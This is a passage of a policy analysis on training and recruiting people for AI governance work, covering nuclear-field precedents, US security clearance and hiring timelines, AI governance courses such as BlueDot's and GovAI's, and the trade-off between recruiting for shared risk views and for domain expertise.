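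Toma, who had spent more than 15 years in philanthropy, predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Her own figures look less dramatic. Longview Philanthropy, a newer funder, expected to give about $10 million a year, which would leave a gap of around $5 million, or 11% of the total. Her stronger point was that the loss would fall heavily on some organisations because they had few other large donors. Tierney (2021), in *‘A big blow’*, appealed to his own centre's supporters after a relationship of more than two decades with MacArthur. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding* found that grantees thought nuclear work was suffering most of the four programmes MacArthur was closing. Yet the final evaluation for the MacArthur Foundation found that many core organisations had made progress on their finances, even though the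 foundation had left "at a sensitive moment". This suggests a serious loss but not a collapse. Testing Toma's prediction would require counting how many experts left the field and finding out who replaced them.

Other important nuclear funders left the field before MacArthur did. Ford turned to other causes after the Cold War, and the W. Alton Jones Foundation closed. Endowments give some protection, but only if the host institution keeps its commitments. In 1978 Ford gave Cornell $500,000 for a permanent fund, and Cornell agreed to add $250,000 and to support its peace studies programme with at least $30,000 a year beyond the fund's income. Cornell never paid the annual sum as agreed. One of its vice presidents warned in 1983 that the university might be falling short of its promises to Ford, but later attempts to make the administration accept the obligation failed. Government money has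 been no safer. The Pentagon's Minerva programme, which funded university research on security, ended in 2025. AI policy programmes also depend on a small number of donors, so they could lose their funding in the same way.

Fellowships can also lose their hosts. Scoville fellows have worked at 41 organisations, but only 25 are still partners, and many of the others have closed or left Washington.

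The field has also had trouble replacing its older experts. Doty and Bundy worried about this in the early 1970s, and the concern returned almost fifty years later, when MacArthur made new talent one of its aims as it left the field. N Square's *Greater Than* drew on 2019 interviews with 72 nuclear professionals in Washington about the state of their field, and N Square asked in a follow-up what advancement might look like if career paths were clear. This suggests that decades of fellowships had not produced enough attractive jobs for fellows to move into afterwards, although none of it measures the age of the workforce.

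### How far the comparison with AI holds

Much nuclear expertise was inside the US government, which owned the weapons, paid for the laboratories that designed them and controlled the secret information about them. An outside researcher who took a government post gained access to information that no university could offer. In AI, companies own the most advanced systems and employ many of the people who understand them best. Someone who leaves an AI company for a regulator may take a pay cut and lose access to the technology. AI policy programmes therefore need to help officials keep learning from people in industry, a problem that Ford's university centres did not face in the same form.

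The contrast is only partial, because nuclear policy always had well-informed outsiders. Carter wrote his study outside government. By 1987 more than half the physicists at the 20 leading American departments had pledged not to work on Reagan's missile defence programme. They could judge whether the system was likely to work and did not need the Pentagon to employ them. Academic AI researchers can play a similar part, but they usually know less than a company's own staff about its newest models.

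A more serious difference is that AI changes faster than nuclear weapons did. A missile can stay in service for decades, so much of what a Harvard fellow learned about nuclear weapons in 1975 was still useful in 1991. AI models change within months, so anything a Horizon applicant knows about particular models may be out of date by the time she starts her placement.

Nunn-Lugar gives some reason to think that slow training can still be useful. The Soviet Union's collapse also changed the facts within months, and Carter's team had to produce a new study. Carter and Perry could respond because they knew how to analyse an unfamiliar danger and two senators already trusted them. This suggests that an AI policy course should spend less time on the features of current models and more on how to test claims about new ones, and that alumni should get regular refreshers.

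Biosecurity is closer to AI than arms control is in where its specialists work, which includes universities, hospitals and companies as well as government. The Johns Hopkins fellowship lets these specialists stay in their jobs and get to know one another. A similar fellowship for AI might let an official call a trusted engineer the day a company releases a new model, whereas a university study would take months. The official would still have to ask who employs the engineer and whether that company stands to gain from the answer.

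## Credentials, security clearances and hiring timelines in government

Engineers and researchers who want to work inside the US government have to meet entry requirements that training programmes don't control. Some employers expect a graduate degree or years of government experience, and some jobs require a security clearance. Hiring is slow, and since 2025 it has also been unpredictable. Depending on the job, someone who applies today could start classified work in about six months or still be waiting after a year.

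### Which credentials matter for which job

Graduate degrees matter more in the executive branch and at think tanks than in Congress, according to 80,000 Hours' *US policy master's degrees*, which draws on conversations with more than two dozen policy professionals. Congressional offices are more willing to hire people with only an undergraduate degree. But people in Washington often move between Congress, agencies and think tanks, and staffers without a graduate degree may find those moves harder.

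The usual graduate degree for policy work is a master's in public policy, international affairs or security studies, which takes about two years. The best-known programmes are fairly easy to enter, accepting 15% to 50% of applicants, and several in Washington hold evening classes so that students can work in policy while they study. Law school takes three years and suits people who want to draft bills or regulations. An American doctorate often takes five or six years and helps most with research posts. 80,000 Hours doesn't generally recommend a science or engineering doctorate just to get into policy. It advises most people to work for one to three years before any graduate degree, partly so that they choose the right one.

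For some jobs, experience counts for more than a degree. Former soldiers and agency staff may already hold a clearance, and the law gives eligible veterans an advantage in competitive federal hiring. Campaign work helps most with political appointments, because a new president wants loyal people. Time in a congressional office helps with committee jobs. Citizenship requirements also limit the options, though many think tanks accept non-citizens and some congressional jobs are open to permanent residents, according to 80,000 Hours.

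Requirements vary widely between job advertisements. In July 2025, Wildeford collected vacancies in *Now is a great time to get a career in AI policy*, including some at IAPS, where he worked. IAPS wanted at least one year of experience for researchers and at least five for senior researchers. Encode, an advocacy group, would consider people early in their careers for a job that included drafting legislation. A Princeton University fellowship that placed people inside federal and state agencies asked for an advanced degree and at least seven years' experience in AI or technology policy.

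In technical research, a paper or code sample can make up for a missing degree, but federal hiring offices have rarely looked for an equivalent. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, estimated in its *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* that agencies assessed applicants' job skills for only about 20% of positions in fiscal year 2024. OPM wants to reach 75% in 2026 and 100% in 2027. If agencies meet those targets, a timed policy memo could partly make up for a policy applicant's missing degree, as working code can for an engineer.

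### How a security clearance works

Many AI policy jobs don't require a security clearance. Only people whose work involves classified information need one, according to *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026). An analyst who studies foreign AI programmes for an intelligence agency will need a clearance, while one who drafts consumer protection rules probably won't. Other sensitive government jobs require a separate "public trust" check, which doesn't give access to classified information.

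The three levels of security clearance are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, in increasing order of the damage a leak could do. Some Top Secret jobs also require approval to see especially sensitive intelligence. Vetting officials treat the two lower levels as moderate risk and Top Secret as high risk.

Nobody can apply for a clearance independently. An agency must sponsor the applicant for a particular job, normally after making a conditional offer, and she must be a US citizen. She then fills in a long questionnaire about her past and gives fingerprints if the job requires them. The government expects her to answer in her own words, without AI. Mistakes cause delays, and in spring 2026 the vetting system rejected 2.9% of cases, which took an average of 12.5 days each to fix.

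After an initial screening, the agency may let an applicant start work based on a preliminary decision or an interim clearance. Meanwhile, an investigator checks records and may interview the applicant. An adjudicator then decides the case by weighing the evidence against 13 published guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign influence, debt, drug use and personal conduct. Very few facts disqualify someone automatically. The adjudicator considers how serious a problem was, how long ago it happened and whether the applicant was honest about it.

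A favourable decision makes a candidate eligible for a clearance, but she can see classified material only if her job requires it and she has signed a nondisclosure agreement. The government then keeps checking her records for as long as she stays in that job. If she moves to a job without classified work, her eligibility lasts for a set period, which can make it easier to return to classified work.

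Many AI researchers have studied or worked with people from other countries, so foreign ties are likely to come up. The questionnaire covers close or continuing contact with foreign nationals to whom the applicant is tied by affection, influence, common interests or obligation. That probably includes a former labmate with whom she still writes papers, but not someone she met once at a conference. No country is blacklisted, but large business or property interests abroad can raise concerns. Dual citizenship is not disqualifying. Before 2017, some departments made dual citizens give up their other nationality or foreign passport. The government-wide rules no longer require this, although an agency can add its own requirements.

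Walsh and colleagues explain that past drug use does not automatically disqualify an applicant, but current use generally does, including marijuana use that is legal under state law. Hiding drug use can do more harm than the use itself. The University of Kansas's *Intelligence Community Tips for the Hiring & Security Clearance Process* tells people who have used drugs within the past year not to apply, so an engineer in California who uses marijuana legally may have to stop a year before she applies for an intelligence job. The Justice Department judges each case separately, and Harvard Law School's *Security Clearances* warns that each US Attorney's office sets its own policy.

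### How long clearances take

The newest government-wide figures are in the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials who oversee vetting. Between January and March 2026, the fastest 90% of cases took an average of 85 days at moderate risk, which includes Secret clearances, and 148 days at high risk, which includes Top Secret clearances. High-risk cases had taken 206 days a year earlier. The council projected 82 and 146 days for April to June, still about twice its targets of 40 and 75 days.

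Employees of defence contractors wait longer. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported recent averages of 197 days for a Secret clearance and 243 for Top Secret. Of those 243 days, the investigation took 97 and the adjudicator's decision took 126, so hiring more investigators would shorten only a stage that makes up less than half of the wait.

The government-wide figures leave out the slowest cases, which the contractor figures include. They also include very large numbers of military recruits, who pull the average away from what contractors experience, according to ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026). A civilian AI specialist could easily wait longer than the government-wide average, especially if she has lived abroad.

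Older figures on clearance waiting times are less reliable. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, checked data from seven agencies for spring 2024 and found that 86% of the figures on waiting times were wrong, a third of them by 20% or more. Much of what the government told Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 understated the wait. Officials told the auditors that they had corrected the main error for data from fiscal year 2025 onwards, so the 2026 figures should be more accurate.

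Most people can start work after a preliminary decision, which took about 11 days for moderate-risk jobs and 24 for high-risk ones in spring 2026. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* estimates that about 80% of workers going through vetting don't have to wait for the full process. Only about half of agencies supplied data, though, and the estimate covers every kind of vetting, so the share for Top Secret jobs may well be lower. Some offices make everyone wait. The intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security, for example, requires a completed clearance before a final job offer, and the clearance takes three to four months on average and up to a year (DHS I&A, *Security Clearance Process*).

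Waits could also grow again. The Pentagon agency that does most investigations had 121,000 pending cases in spring 2026, up from 101,000 the quarter before. Someone who already holds a clearance needs only about two days of vetting to move to another part of the Pentagon, which gives serving officers and officials a large head start over equally able outsiders.

### Routes into a federal job

Most civil service jobs use competitive hiring, in which an agency advertises a post, rates the applicants and applies veterans' preference. The average hire took 101 days in fiscal year 2024, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has set a target of 80. Critical technical posts often take six to nine months to fill, according to rebuilding.tech's *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent*, which argues for changing the system.

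When a job has a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need, OPM can grant an agency direct-hire authority, which speeds up hiring by letting the agency appoint any qualified applicant without ranking the others or applying veterans' preference. The new employee still goes through vetting, so the authority saves less time when a job requires a full clearance from the first day. Many managers also don't know how to use the flexible hiring options available to them, according to FAS's *Flexible Hiring Resources For Federal Managers*.

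A political appointment skips the competition too. It can give a newcomer unusual influence early on, but usually ends with the administration.

Term posts last for a fixed period, and Tech Talent Project's *Federal Government Hiring Playbook* calls them tours of duty to distinguish them from permanent careers. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a university or qualifying nonprofit lend an employee to an agency for up to two years at a time. Outside fellowships such as Horizon's also avoid much of the slow hiring process.

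### What changed from 2025

President Trump imposed a hiring freeze on taking office in January 2025. B2BLocal reported that the Justice Department and the housing department withdrew offers made through early-career programmes. In February agencies dismissed thousands of probationary employees, mostly recent recruits in their first year or two, who had weaker appeal rights than longer-serving staff.

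The Presidential Management Fellows programme ended the same month. President Carter had created it in 1977, and it had become a main route from graduate school into the civil service. In Government Executive's *‘Salting the earth’* (2025), experts said the aim was to make the federal bureaucracy impossible to rebuild. OPM's *Sunset of the Pathways Presidential Management Fellows Program* later removed the programme's regulations, so a future president could not simply reopen applications. The 80,000 Hours guide to master's degrees still gives the fellowship as an example of what a degree can lead to, but the fellowship is no longer a reason to take one.

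About 317,000 federal employees left in 2025 and about 68,000 joined, according to FedManager's *Federal Workforce Cuts Beating Administration Goals; Agencies to Review Senior Executive Staffing*. OPM attributed more than 90% of the departures to voluntary programmes and natural attrition, and argued that the hiring freeze had forced agencies to hire only for essential work.

By spring 2026 the government was recruiting young people again. Fortune (2026) called this a departure from the early cuts, which had hit entry-level employees hardest. The methods included job sites for students and shared advertisements across agencies, which the Biden administration had also used (Newhouse, 2026, *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*). In August OPM set a goal that at least 33% of hires from outside government should be early in their careers (Newhouse,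 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

The largest new scheme for technologists is Tech Force, which began in December 2025 and offers early-career workers two-year jobs. It aimed to recruit 1,000 people in its first cohort, but by May 2026 it had hired about 200, of whom only 10 had started work. The number at work rose to about 60 in June and about 500 by 17 November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The gap between hires and starts in May shows that choosing people was not the only obstacle. A senior Energy Department official blamed lengthy onboarding. Another official was temporarily placed on administrative leave after writing in a post that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult. OPM says Tech Force will reach its goal.

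Tech Force has since added branches for particular agencies, including one at the Pentagon (Graham, June 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). These schemes recruit technologists, so someone who wants to write AI rules may still have to find a policy job afterwards.

Senior civil servants have also lost job security. In June 2026 President Trump moved nearly 8,000 policy positions into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, and the president can dismiss the people who hold them at will. OPM had first estimated that the category might cover 50,000 people, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will* (2026). About 97% of the positions are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale, as FedAgent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career* reported.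 A new analyst is unlikely to hold one of these positions but might hope to reach one after 15 years.

### One recruit's timeline

Suppose a machine-learning engineer with four years' experience applies on 4 January 2027 for a permanent job analysing export controls, and the job requires a Top Secret clearance.

In the best case, the agency meets OPM's 80-day hiring target, counted here from the candidate's application, and makes a conditional offer after 45 days. She starts work after a preliminary clearance decision, and her clearance takes the 146 days that the council projected for spring 2026. In the slow case, the agency needs six months to make an offer, the clearance takes a year, and the office won't let her start without it.

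| Stage | Best case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Applies | 4 January 2027 | 4 January 2027 |
| Receives a conditional offer | Mid-February 2027 | Early July 2027 |
| Starts work | Late March 2027 | July 2028 |
| Has a Top Secret clearance | Mid-July 2027 | July 2028 |
| Finishes a one-year probation | Late March 2028 | July 2029 |

She therefore waits just over six months to start cleared work in the best case and 18 months in the slow case. Few people will get the best case, because it assumes that the agency meets a target well below the 2024 average and that her background raises no questions. She could also do worse than the slow case, since a hiring freeze could cancel her offer.

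Under an order President Trump signed in April 2025, a new employee's job now ends with her probation unless the agency certifies that keeping her serves the public interest. Even in the best case, she has no secure permanent job until almost 15 months after applying.

### Long careers and short AI timelines

Many forecasters expect AI to outperform people at most intellectual work within a few years. If they are right, the traditional route into policy may take too long. Someone who begins a two-year master's in autumn 2027 would finish in mid-2029. If hiring is slow, they might not start work that requires a security clearance until the end of 2030. A law degree would take a year longer. A doctorate begun at the same time would end in 2032 or 2033, with job applications still to come.

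Whether it is worth training longer before entering government depends on when the most important decisions about AI will be made. If they all come at one moment, equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten years, someone who takes a job she can get within a year has a 90% chance of being ready. Someone who takes a degree first and is ready after three and a half years has a 65% chance. She must then be about 1.4 times as useful to justify the wait, which seems quite possible with better training and a more senior job. If the period is five years instead of ten, the chances are 80% and 30%, and she must be about 2.7 times as useful.

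The calculation probably undervalues long careers. Some of the most important government decisions about AI may come after the technology has changed the economy, and senior officials usually have more influence over such decisions than new recruits do. Relationships also take years to build, as Carter and Perry's did with Senators Nunn and Lugar. Finally, forecasts can be wrong, and a person who skips a degree because she expects everything to be settled by 2030 could lack the qualification that senior jobs require in 2035.

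However, long civil service careers have become riskier for other reasons. The fellowship that brought many graduates into government has closed, and the senior policy positions these careers lead to have lost their job protections. These changes weaken the case for a slow route, even for someone who expects AI to progress slowly.

Some routes into policy work take a year or less, mostly outside the civil service. Congressional offices place less weight on degrees. Think tanks and advocacy groups can hire in weeks if they have the money, and some start people on short contracts. Wildeford listed one at The Future Society that paid $440 to $523 a day for one to six months of work on preparing the US government for AI crises. The Princeton fellowship was advertised in July 2025 for placements starting between July and December, so an experienced specialist could have been working at an agency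 within six months.

Fast routes also have weaknesses. A six-month contract may end before anyone in government trusts the person holding it. The newest employees were also the easiest to dismiss in February 2025, so joining quickly doesn't guarantee still being in government when important decisions are made.

For most people early in their careers, the evidence favours taking a policy job first and adding qualifications alongside it. An engineer could join a congressional office or think tank in 2027, take a master's in the evenings at a Washington university, and apply for cleared posts while she works. An 18-month wait for a clearance is much less of a problem when she already has a useful job. Someone close to finishing a law degree or doctorate has more reason to finish first, because leaving would save little time and they might need the degree later.

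## Introductory courses in AI governance

An introductory course lets someone try out AI policy before leaving a job or starting a degree. Most students lack either technical or policy knowledge. A machine-learning engineer may know how developers build and test a model, but not which agency could demand a test or whether that agency has the legal power and staff to run one. A lawyer or congressional aide may know how agencies work but be unable to tell whether a company's evidence supports its safety claims. Both usually need practice explaining a technical problem to a busy official on one page.

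If engineers and lawyers study together, part of the class will already know some of each week's material. But the engineers can explain safety tests to the lawyers and learn from them what a regulator could do with the results.

### Choices in designing a course

BlueDot Impact lists a free 90-minute introduction for complete newcomers and group courses that take 25 to 40 hours. In 2023 its courses took about five hours a week for two or three months, because it expected the most skilled people to have demanding jobs already. It now also teaches whole courses in a single week, which suits people between jobs but leaves less time to redraft written work and try out ideas on colleagues.

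Lectures can be repeated for any number of people with little extra work. Discussion groups take more work because each one needs a leader, but participants must defend their views aloud, as they would in a policy job. On its June 2024 technical course, BlueDot Impact put five to eight people in each group with an expert facilitator. Two years earlier it had struggled to find enough facilitators and sent last-minute messages to its contacts. It now recruits Teaching Fellows, who each lead several groups, and tests them first in a mock discussion.

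Courses also differ in how selective they are. BlueDot offered places to 342 of the 450 people who applied for its 2022 course on technical AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The Center for AI and Digital Policy had more than 1,500 applications for 400 places in its semester-long policy clinics, according to UMass Amherst (2025). Less selective courses give a chance to people whose potential doesn't show on an application form. BlueDot expected at least a quarter of the participants in an earlier course, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course*, to come from outside policymaking, policy research and technical work. But uncommitted participants may stop attending and spoil the discussion for everyone else, so BlueDot now breaks up groups with poor attendance and moves the remaining members to other groups.

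Some exercises come closer to policy work. In Aalborg University's *AI Governance and Ethics*, students write a brief of 2,000 to 3,000 words for Denmark's digitisation minister, so they must consider what the minister can do. Role-play can teach how governments and companies react to one another. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about possible AI futures, and reported that races between developers repeatedly made the simulated world less stable. They believed the game helped players grasp how complex and uncertain AI governance is. That is the judgement of the people who ran the games, and testing players before and after would give better evidence.

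### BlueDot's governance course

BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* is a free online course about governing the most advanced AI models. Participants complete its six units over six days or six weeks. Each unit consists of four to five hours of readings and exercises, then a two-hour discussion led by a Teaching Fellow who works in AI governance. The whole course takes about 40 hours and requires no technical qualification.

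Unit 1 of the outline in BlueDot Impact's *Power, Windows, and Dependencies* covers how to judge claims about what AI can do. Participants study independent tests and system cards (developers' descriptions of a new model's abilities and risks), then do a briefing exercise. Unit 2 covers the institutions that might act on such evidence. Its topics include companies' safety policies, regulators' powers to investigate, and the approaches of China and the UK, and it ends with a mapping exercise.

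In Unit 3, participants compare large-scale proposals. BlueDot Impact's *Face off* compares Plan S, a moratorium on developing more advanced AI, with Plan A, which lets development continue under safety conditions that other countries can verify. Participants trace how each plan is supposed to lead to a good outcome and look for the assumption most likely to fail. The same team wrote both plans and prefers Plan A, so BlueDot adds a treaty summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt. Participants may reject both plans if they can name a shared premise they disagree with.

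Unit 4 supposes that an intelligence explosion has begun, with AI speeding up AI research so much that institutions cannot keep pace. BlueDot Impact's *Governance Under Acceleration* has each participant choose a proposal, find the first point at which it would break, and redesign it. Participants specify the legal authority, information and staff the new version would need, then write a one-page brief that includes what the changes would cost.

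Unit 5 covers disputed questions such as whether companies should publish their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run or modify a model. Participants write a page on their own position, the strongest argument against it and what would change their mind. In August 2026, BlueDot still labelled three of the unit's five questions as work in progress.

In Unit 6, participants plan their next step using BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point*. They list their skills, contacts and financial limits, choose one action for the next 30 days and draft a six-month plan. The rest of the group then looks for the strongest argument against the plan.

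The exercises are good practice for finding weaknesses in a proposal. They are less useful for learning how a government office works, since no unit is devoted to how Congress passes a bill or an agency gets its budget. MATS's interviewees complained that technical candidates lacked this kind of knowledge, and Horizon teaches it to its fellows before they start work. An engineer who finishes BlueDot's course will probably still need to learn it elsewhere.

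BlueDot's course page lists 25 organisations where alumni work, but doesn't give the number of people who enrol or finish. BlueDot wasn't tracking attendance at the start of 2023, but by the end of that year it had built a video system that recorded who came to each session, so it could probably publish completion rates.

BlueDot estimated in its account of 2023 that more than 100 local groups were using its courses. One current example is AI Safety Montréal's *Frontier AI Governance course*, which was planned for 12 people, with three-hour meetings on six Tuesday evenings in November and December 2026.

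### GovAI's Policy Program

GovAI's part-time Policy Program is longer than BlueDot's course and focuses more on current American policy. The autumn 2026 round was for people already in federal government or at think tanks, including interns and junior staff, whether or not they already worked on AI. Participants spent about 60 hours on the program over twelve weeks, with three hours of reading and a two-hour weekday evening meeting each week.

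Participants learn how developers build general-purpose AI and what chips, energy and data centres it requires. They then study the technology's effects on the economy and national security, companies' own safety rules, and regulation in the United States and abroad. Each week they can question an expert. Past speakers have included White House science staff and people who helped draft state and federal proposals.

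GovAI also fits the programme around government jobs in small ways. It provides dinner for people who attend in person, tries to keep the cost to $20 per person, and tells them to check with their employer's ethics office before accepting it.

Participants can list the programme on a CV only if they attend nine of the twelve sessions, write a short policy memo or op-ed, and pass an oral exam. An employer therefore learns more from this line than from a certificate of attendance. The exam also guards against memos written by AI, since participants have to discuss the subject unaided.

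GovAI first tried the programme in 2023 and ran an improved remote version in 2025. Sixteen people completed it, and 90% of those who answered a survey said they would strongly recommend it. With so few participants, that could mean nine out of ten respondents. GovAI's annual report doesn't give the number who started, and anyone who dropped out was probably less satisfied.

### Stanford's route to Washington

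Stanford's ethics centre and institute for human-centred AI (HAI) set up the Tech Ethics and Policy Fellowship in 2023 because they were concerned that fewer than 1% of new AI doctoral graduates enter public service. Graduate applicants must already have completed technical coursework. The fellowship trains its fellows in policy and places them in a ten-week summer job at an executive agency, congressional office or think tank. Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy* (2024) describes the second cohort, which had 12 fellows.

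One of them, Allison Jia, had studied biomechanical engineering and computer science. She joined the Senate committee on homeland security, where she helped finish a bill on how federal agencies buy and use AI. Her team consulted more than 100 companies, agencies and other groups. When she thought the bill defined a term badly, she researched it and presented her evidence, and the committee staff made the changes. A fellow from the previous summer had helped organise a hearing that contributed to the same bill.

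A reading group cannot offer this experience, or a Senate supervisor who can later recommend the student to another office. But the fellowship is open only to Stanford students, and each fellow needs a host, so it cannot easily grow to the size of an online course. It also doesn't always lead straight to a policy career. Of the three fellows HAI profiled, Jia planned to keep building her technical skills, with policy as a longer-term goal, another wanted to pursue healthcare start-ups, and the third had become interested in state education policy.

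Stanford students can also study AI governance in an ordinary class. Persily, Reich and colleagues from the law school and the political science and computer science departments teach it jointly. Together they have a wider range of expertise than a single facilitator is likely to have.

### Do courses change careers?

Organisers can easily count attendance and ask whether people liked a course. Showing that the course changed anyone's career is much harder, because people who volunteer for 40 hours of study may already have been planning a career change. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* calls direct measurement of a course's impact very difficult. Even if BlueDot knew how much good its graduates did and how much the course contributed, changes would be slow to appear, because people often need further training before they have much effect.

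BlueDot advertises on its website that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define an impactful role or explain how it got the figure. BlueDot has more than 10,000 alumni, so 25% would be more than 2,500 people. On the same page, it says that only a few thousand people in the world are working to make AI go well. Either BlueDot trained much of the field, or the 25% is based on a smaller group of graduates or counts a very broad set of jobs.

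A more informative study followed the 342 people admitted to BlueDot's 2022 alignment course. From application forms, BlueDot judged that 18 (5%) were already working on AI safety. By early 2024, it counted 123 (36%) working on AI safety roughly full time, based on online profiles and a survey of alumni.

Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had wanted such a career before the course. BlueDot believed that most of the other 20 would have been doing something else without it. If all 20 changed careers because of the course, it redirected about 6% of participants. At BlueDot's reported cost of £440 per student, each career change would have cost about £7,500, which is very cheap. The course may also have helped some of the 85 find work sooner. But AI attracted far more attention and money between 2022 and 2024, so some of the 20 might have changed their plans anyway. The course was also technical, so its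 results may not apply to governance courses, whose graduates depend more on government offices that BlueDot has no influence over.

BlueDot compared participants with their own earlier plans, not with the 108 applicants who received no offer. Looking up what those 108 went on to do would have been a useful check, though an imperfect one if the stronger applicants got the places. An oversubscribed course could make a fairer comparison by drawing lots among everyone who met its standard, then checking both groups' jobs two years later. If 10% of those without places entered the field and the course raised that to 16%, a study would need about 490 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. GovAI's programme is far too small for this, but BlueDot could do it by pooling several rounds.

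It is also unclear how much employers value these courses. BlueDot Impact says that AI safety organisations treat its 30-hour introductory course as a strong sign of motivation, but it has an interest in saying so. The more specialised Canadian AI Policy Course accepts BlueDot's governance course as sufficient background for applicants. Neither is evidence that a congressional office would value these courses. For now, the best reasons to take a free course are to learn the subject and find out whether one enjoys it.

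### The emphasis on catastrophic risk

BlueDot's syllabus focuses on catastrophic risk from AI. One objection is that beginners may take this for the whole of AI governance, when many officials spend more time on privacy, discrimination or faulty software. The spread of BlueDot's material makes the objection more serious. Nie's *AI Governance* adapted the 2023 syllabus for a course at Sciences Po, a French university. A learning site for Britain's National Health Service lists BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance for Policy Makers* (2025), an introduction to reducing "extreme risks". A hospital manager who opens it may instead be looking for help with patient records or a diagnostic tool.

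BlueDot now states the scope more plainly. Its course page says the course focuses on frontier AI and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and does not cover corporate compliance. That focus is reasonable for people who want to specialise, since forty hours is little time for even one difficult subject. People who want a wider view can find it elsewhere, such as in a Harvard Kennedy School course that covers labour markets, international competition, and harms ranging from privacy and fairness problems to threats to human existence.

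The content has changed as well. Reynolds, a participant, copied the 2023 reading list in *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*. The week just before regulation covered why AI safety is difficult and included a compilation on how misaligned AI might cause catastrophe. The current course starts with how to evaluate evidence and includes more disagreement. Its unit on open weights covers their economic benefits and value for privacy as well as their dangers. BlueDot Impact's *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion* tells participants that most of their readings treat AI governance as a problem of control, then assigns an essay by Michael Nielsen that questions this. Nielsen argues that the deeper danger is the power that advanced knowledge gives to whoever has it. Another reading raises the question of whether strong central oversight would invite abuse.

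These changes widen the debate about how to handle very powerful AI, but they don't address whether policy workers should focus on that problem or on others, such as biased hiring software. The current course also recommends some familiarity with AI risks, and most people take BlueDot's general introduction first, so many of them will already believe the danger is serious when they start.

A syllabus can cover other concerns without losing its focus. ILINA, a Kenyan programme, introduces its seminar with the possibility of catastrophic risk but also covers what fairness requires in AI safety. In Unit 5, BlueDot could similarly have participants advise a legislator who has time for only one AI bill this year and must choose between catastrophic risk, privacy and employment. This would test participants' priorities and resemble the work they hope to do.

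## Choosing recruits for shared views on risk or for domain expertise

Some applicants for AI policy fellowships worry deeply about catastrophic risk from AI. Others know more about law, defence, chips, biology or how a bill gets through a committee. Few stand out in both respects, so organisers with limited places must decide how much weight to give each.

People who fear that advanced AI might kill millions can still disagree about policy, such as whether to license its developers. Many people outside effective altruism also share this concern. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. A programme could require some concern about catastrophic risk and still recruit from most of the population.

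### The case for shared views

Much policy work happens without close supervision. A fellow may be the only person in her office who follows AI, and her supervisor may not be able to tell whether she read a 200-page safety report or skimmed the summary. Someone who cares about the subject is more likely to read the whole report. BlueDot's hiring managers wanted people with a reason beyond money to do the work. They looked for candidates who could explain in their own words why AI risk matters, and who had ideally made career choices that reflected that view.

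Research on US government purchasing gives some support to the idea that shared aims affect effort. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) followed procurement officers through changes of president, so each officer's politics matched the leadership's at some times and not at others. Contracts had larger cost overruns and longer delays when the officer's politics did not match, apparently because the officers were less motivated. In their 2021 working paper, Spenkuch and colleagues found that overruns under mismatched officers were 8% higher than the average overrun. If a typical contract ran 10% over budget, a mismatched officer's would run about 10.8% over.

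That effect is modest, and it concerns agreement with the officer's own political leaders. A fellow works for her host office, so a programme that chose her for agreeing with its donors could still send her to an office whose aims she doesn't share.

Recruits' views on risk may also affect how long they stay in the field. A chip engineer with a passing interest in policy may go back to industry after a year, while someone who thinks the stakes are enormous has a reason to stay and might keep working on the problem even if she moves elsewhere. When Open Philanthropy launched its technology policy fellowship in 2021, it expected some fellows to leave government for AI governance jobs at technology companies or effective altruist organisations, and thought their policy experience would be useful there too. This argument is plausible, but testing it would require comparing retention rates between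 fellows who were more and less worried about AI risk when they applied.

Shared views could also affect how much more a fellow contributes than whoever would otherwise have filled the job. Talos Network, which trains and places people in European AI governance, listed several uncertainties in a fundraising post, including whether experienced fellows have more impact than junior ones. A commenter replied that the list left out the biggest question, which was whether Talos fellows reduce existential risk from AI more than the people who would otherwise get the jobs. A supporter of selecting for concern could answer that the other candidate would have paid less attention to catastrophic risk. But if the host has already decided that the job is about advanced AI, the other candidate might have worked on the same problems and known more about European law.

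### The case for expertise

Host offices take on fellows to help with their own work, and Representative Moran asked for an AI fellow with expertise. A former export lawyer who spots a loophole in a draft rule can persuade colleagues who don't share her opinion of AI. Expertise also leads to better rules. A fellow who is very worried about dangerous AI projects but doesn't know how companies resell chips may draft a restriction that a buyer can avoid by using a middleman.

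Selecting for one belief can also produce a cohort whose members have read the same things and make the same mistakes. If everyone expects the main danger to come from a few large developers, nobody may ask whether a proposed rule would miss smaller ones. People from defence, biology or civil liberties law are more likely to raise different objections.

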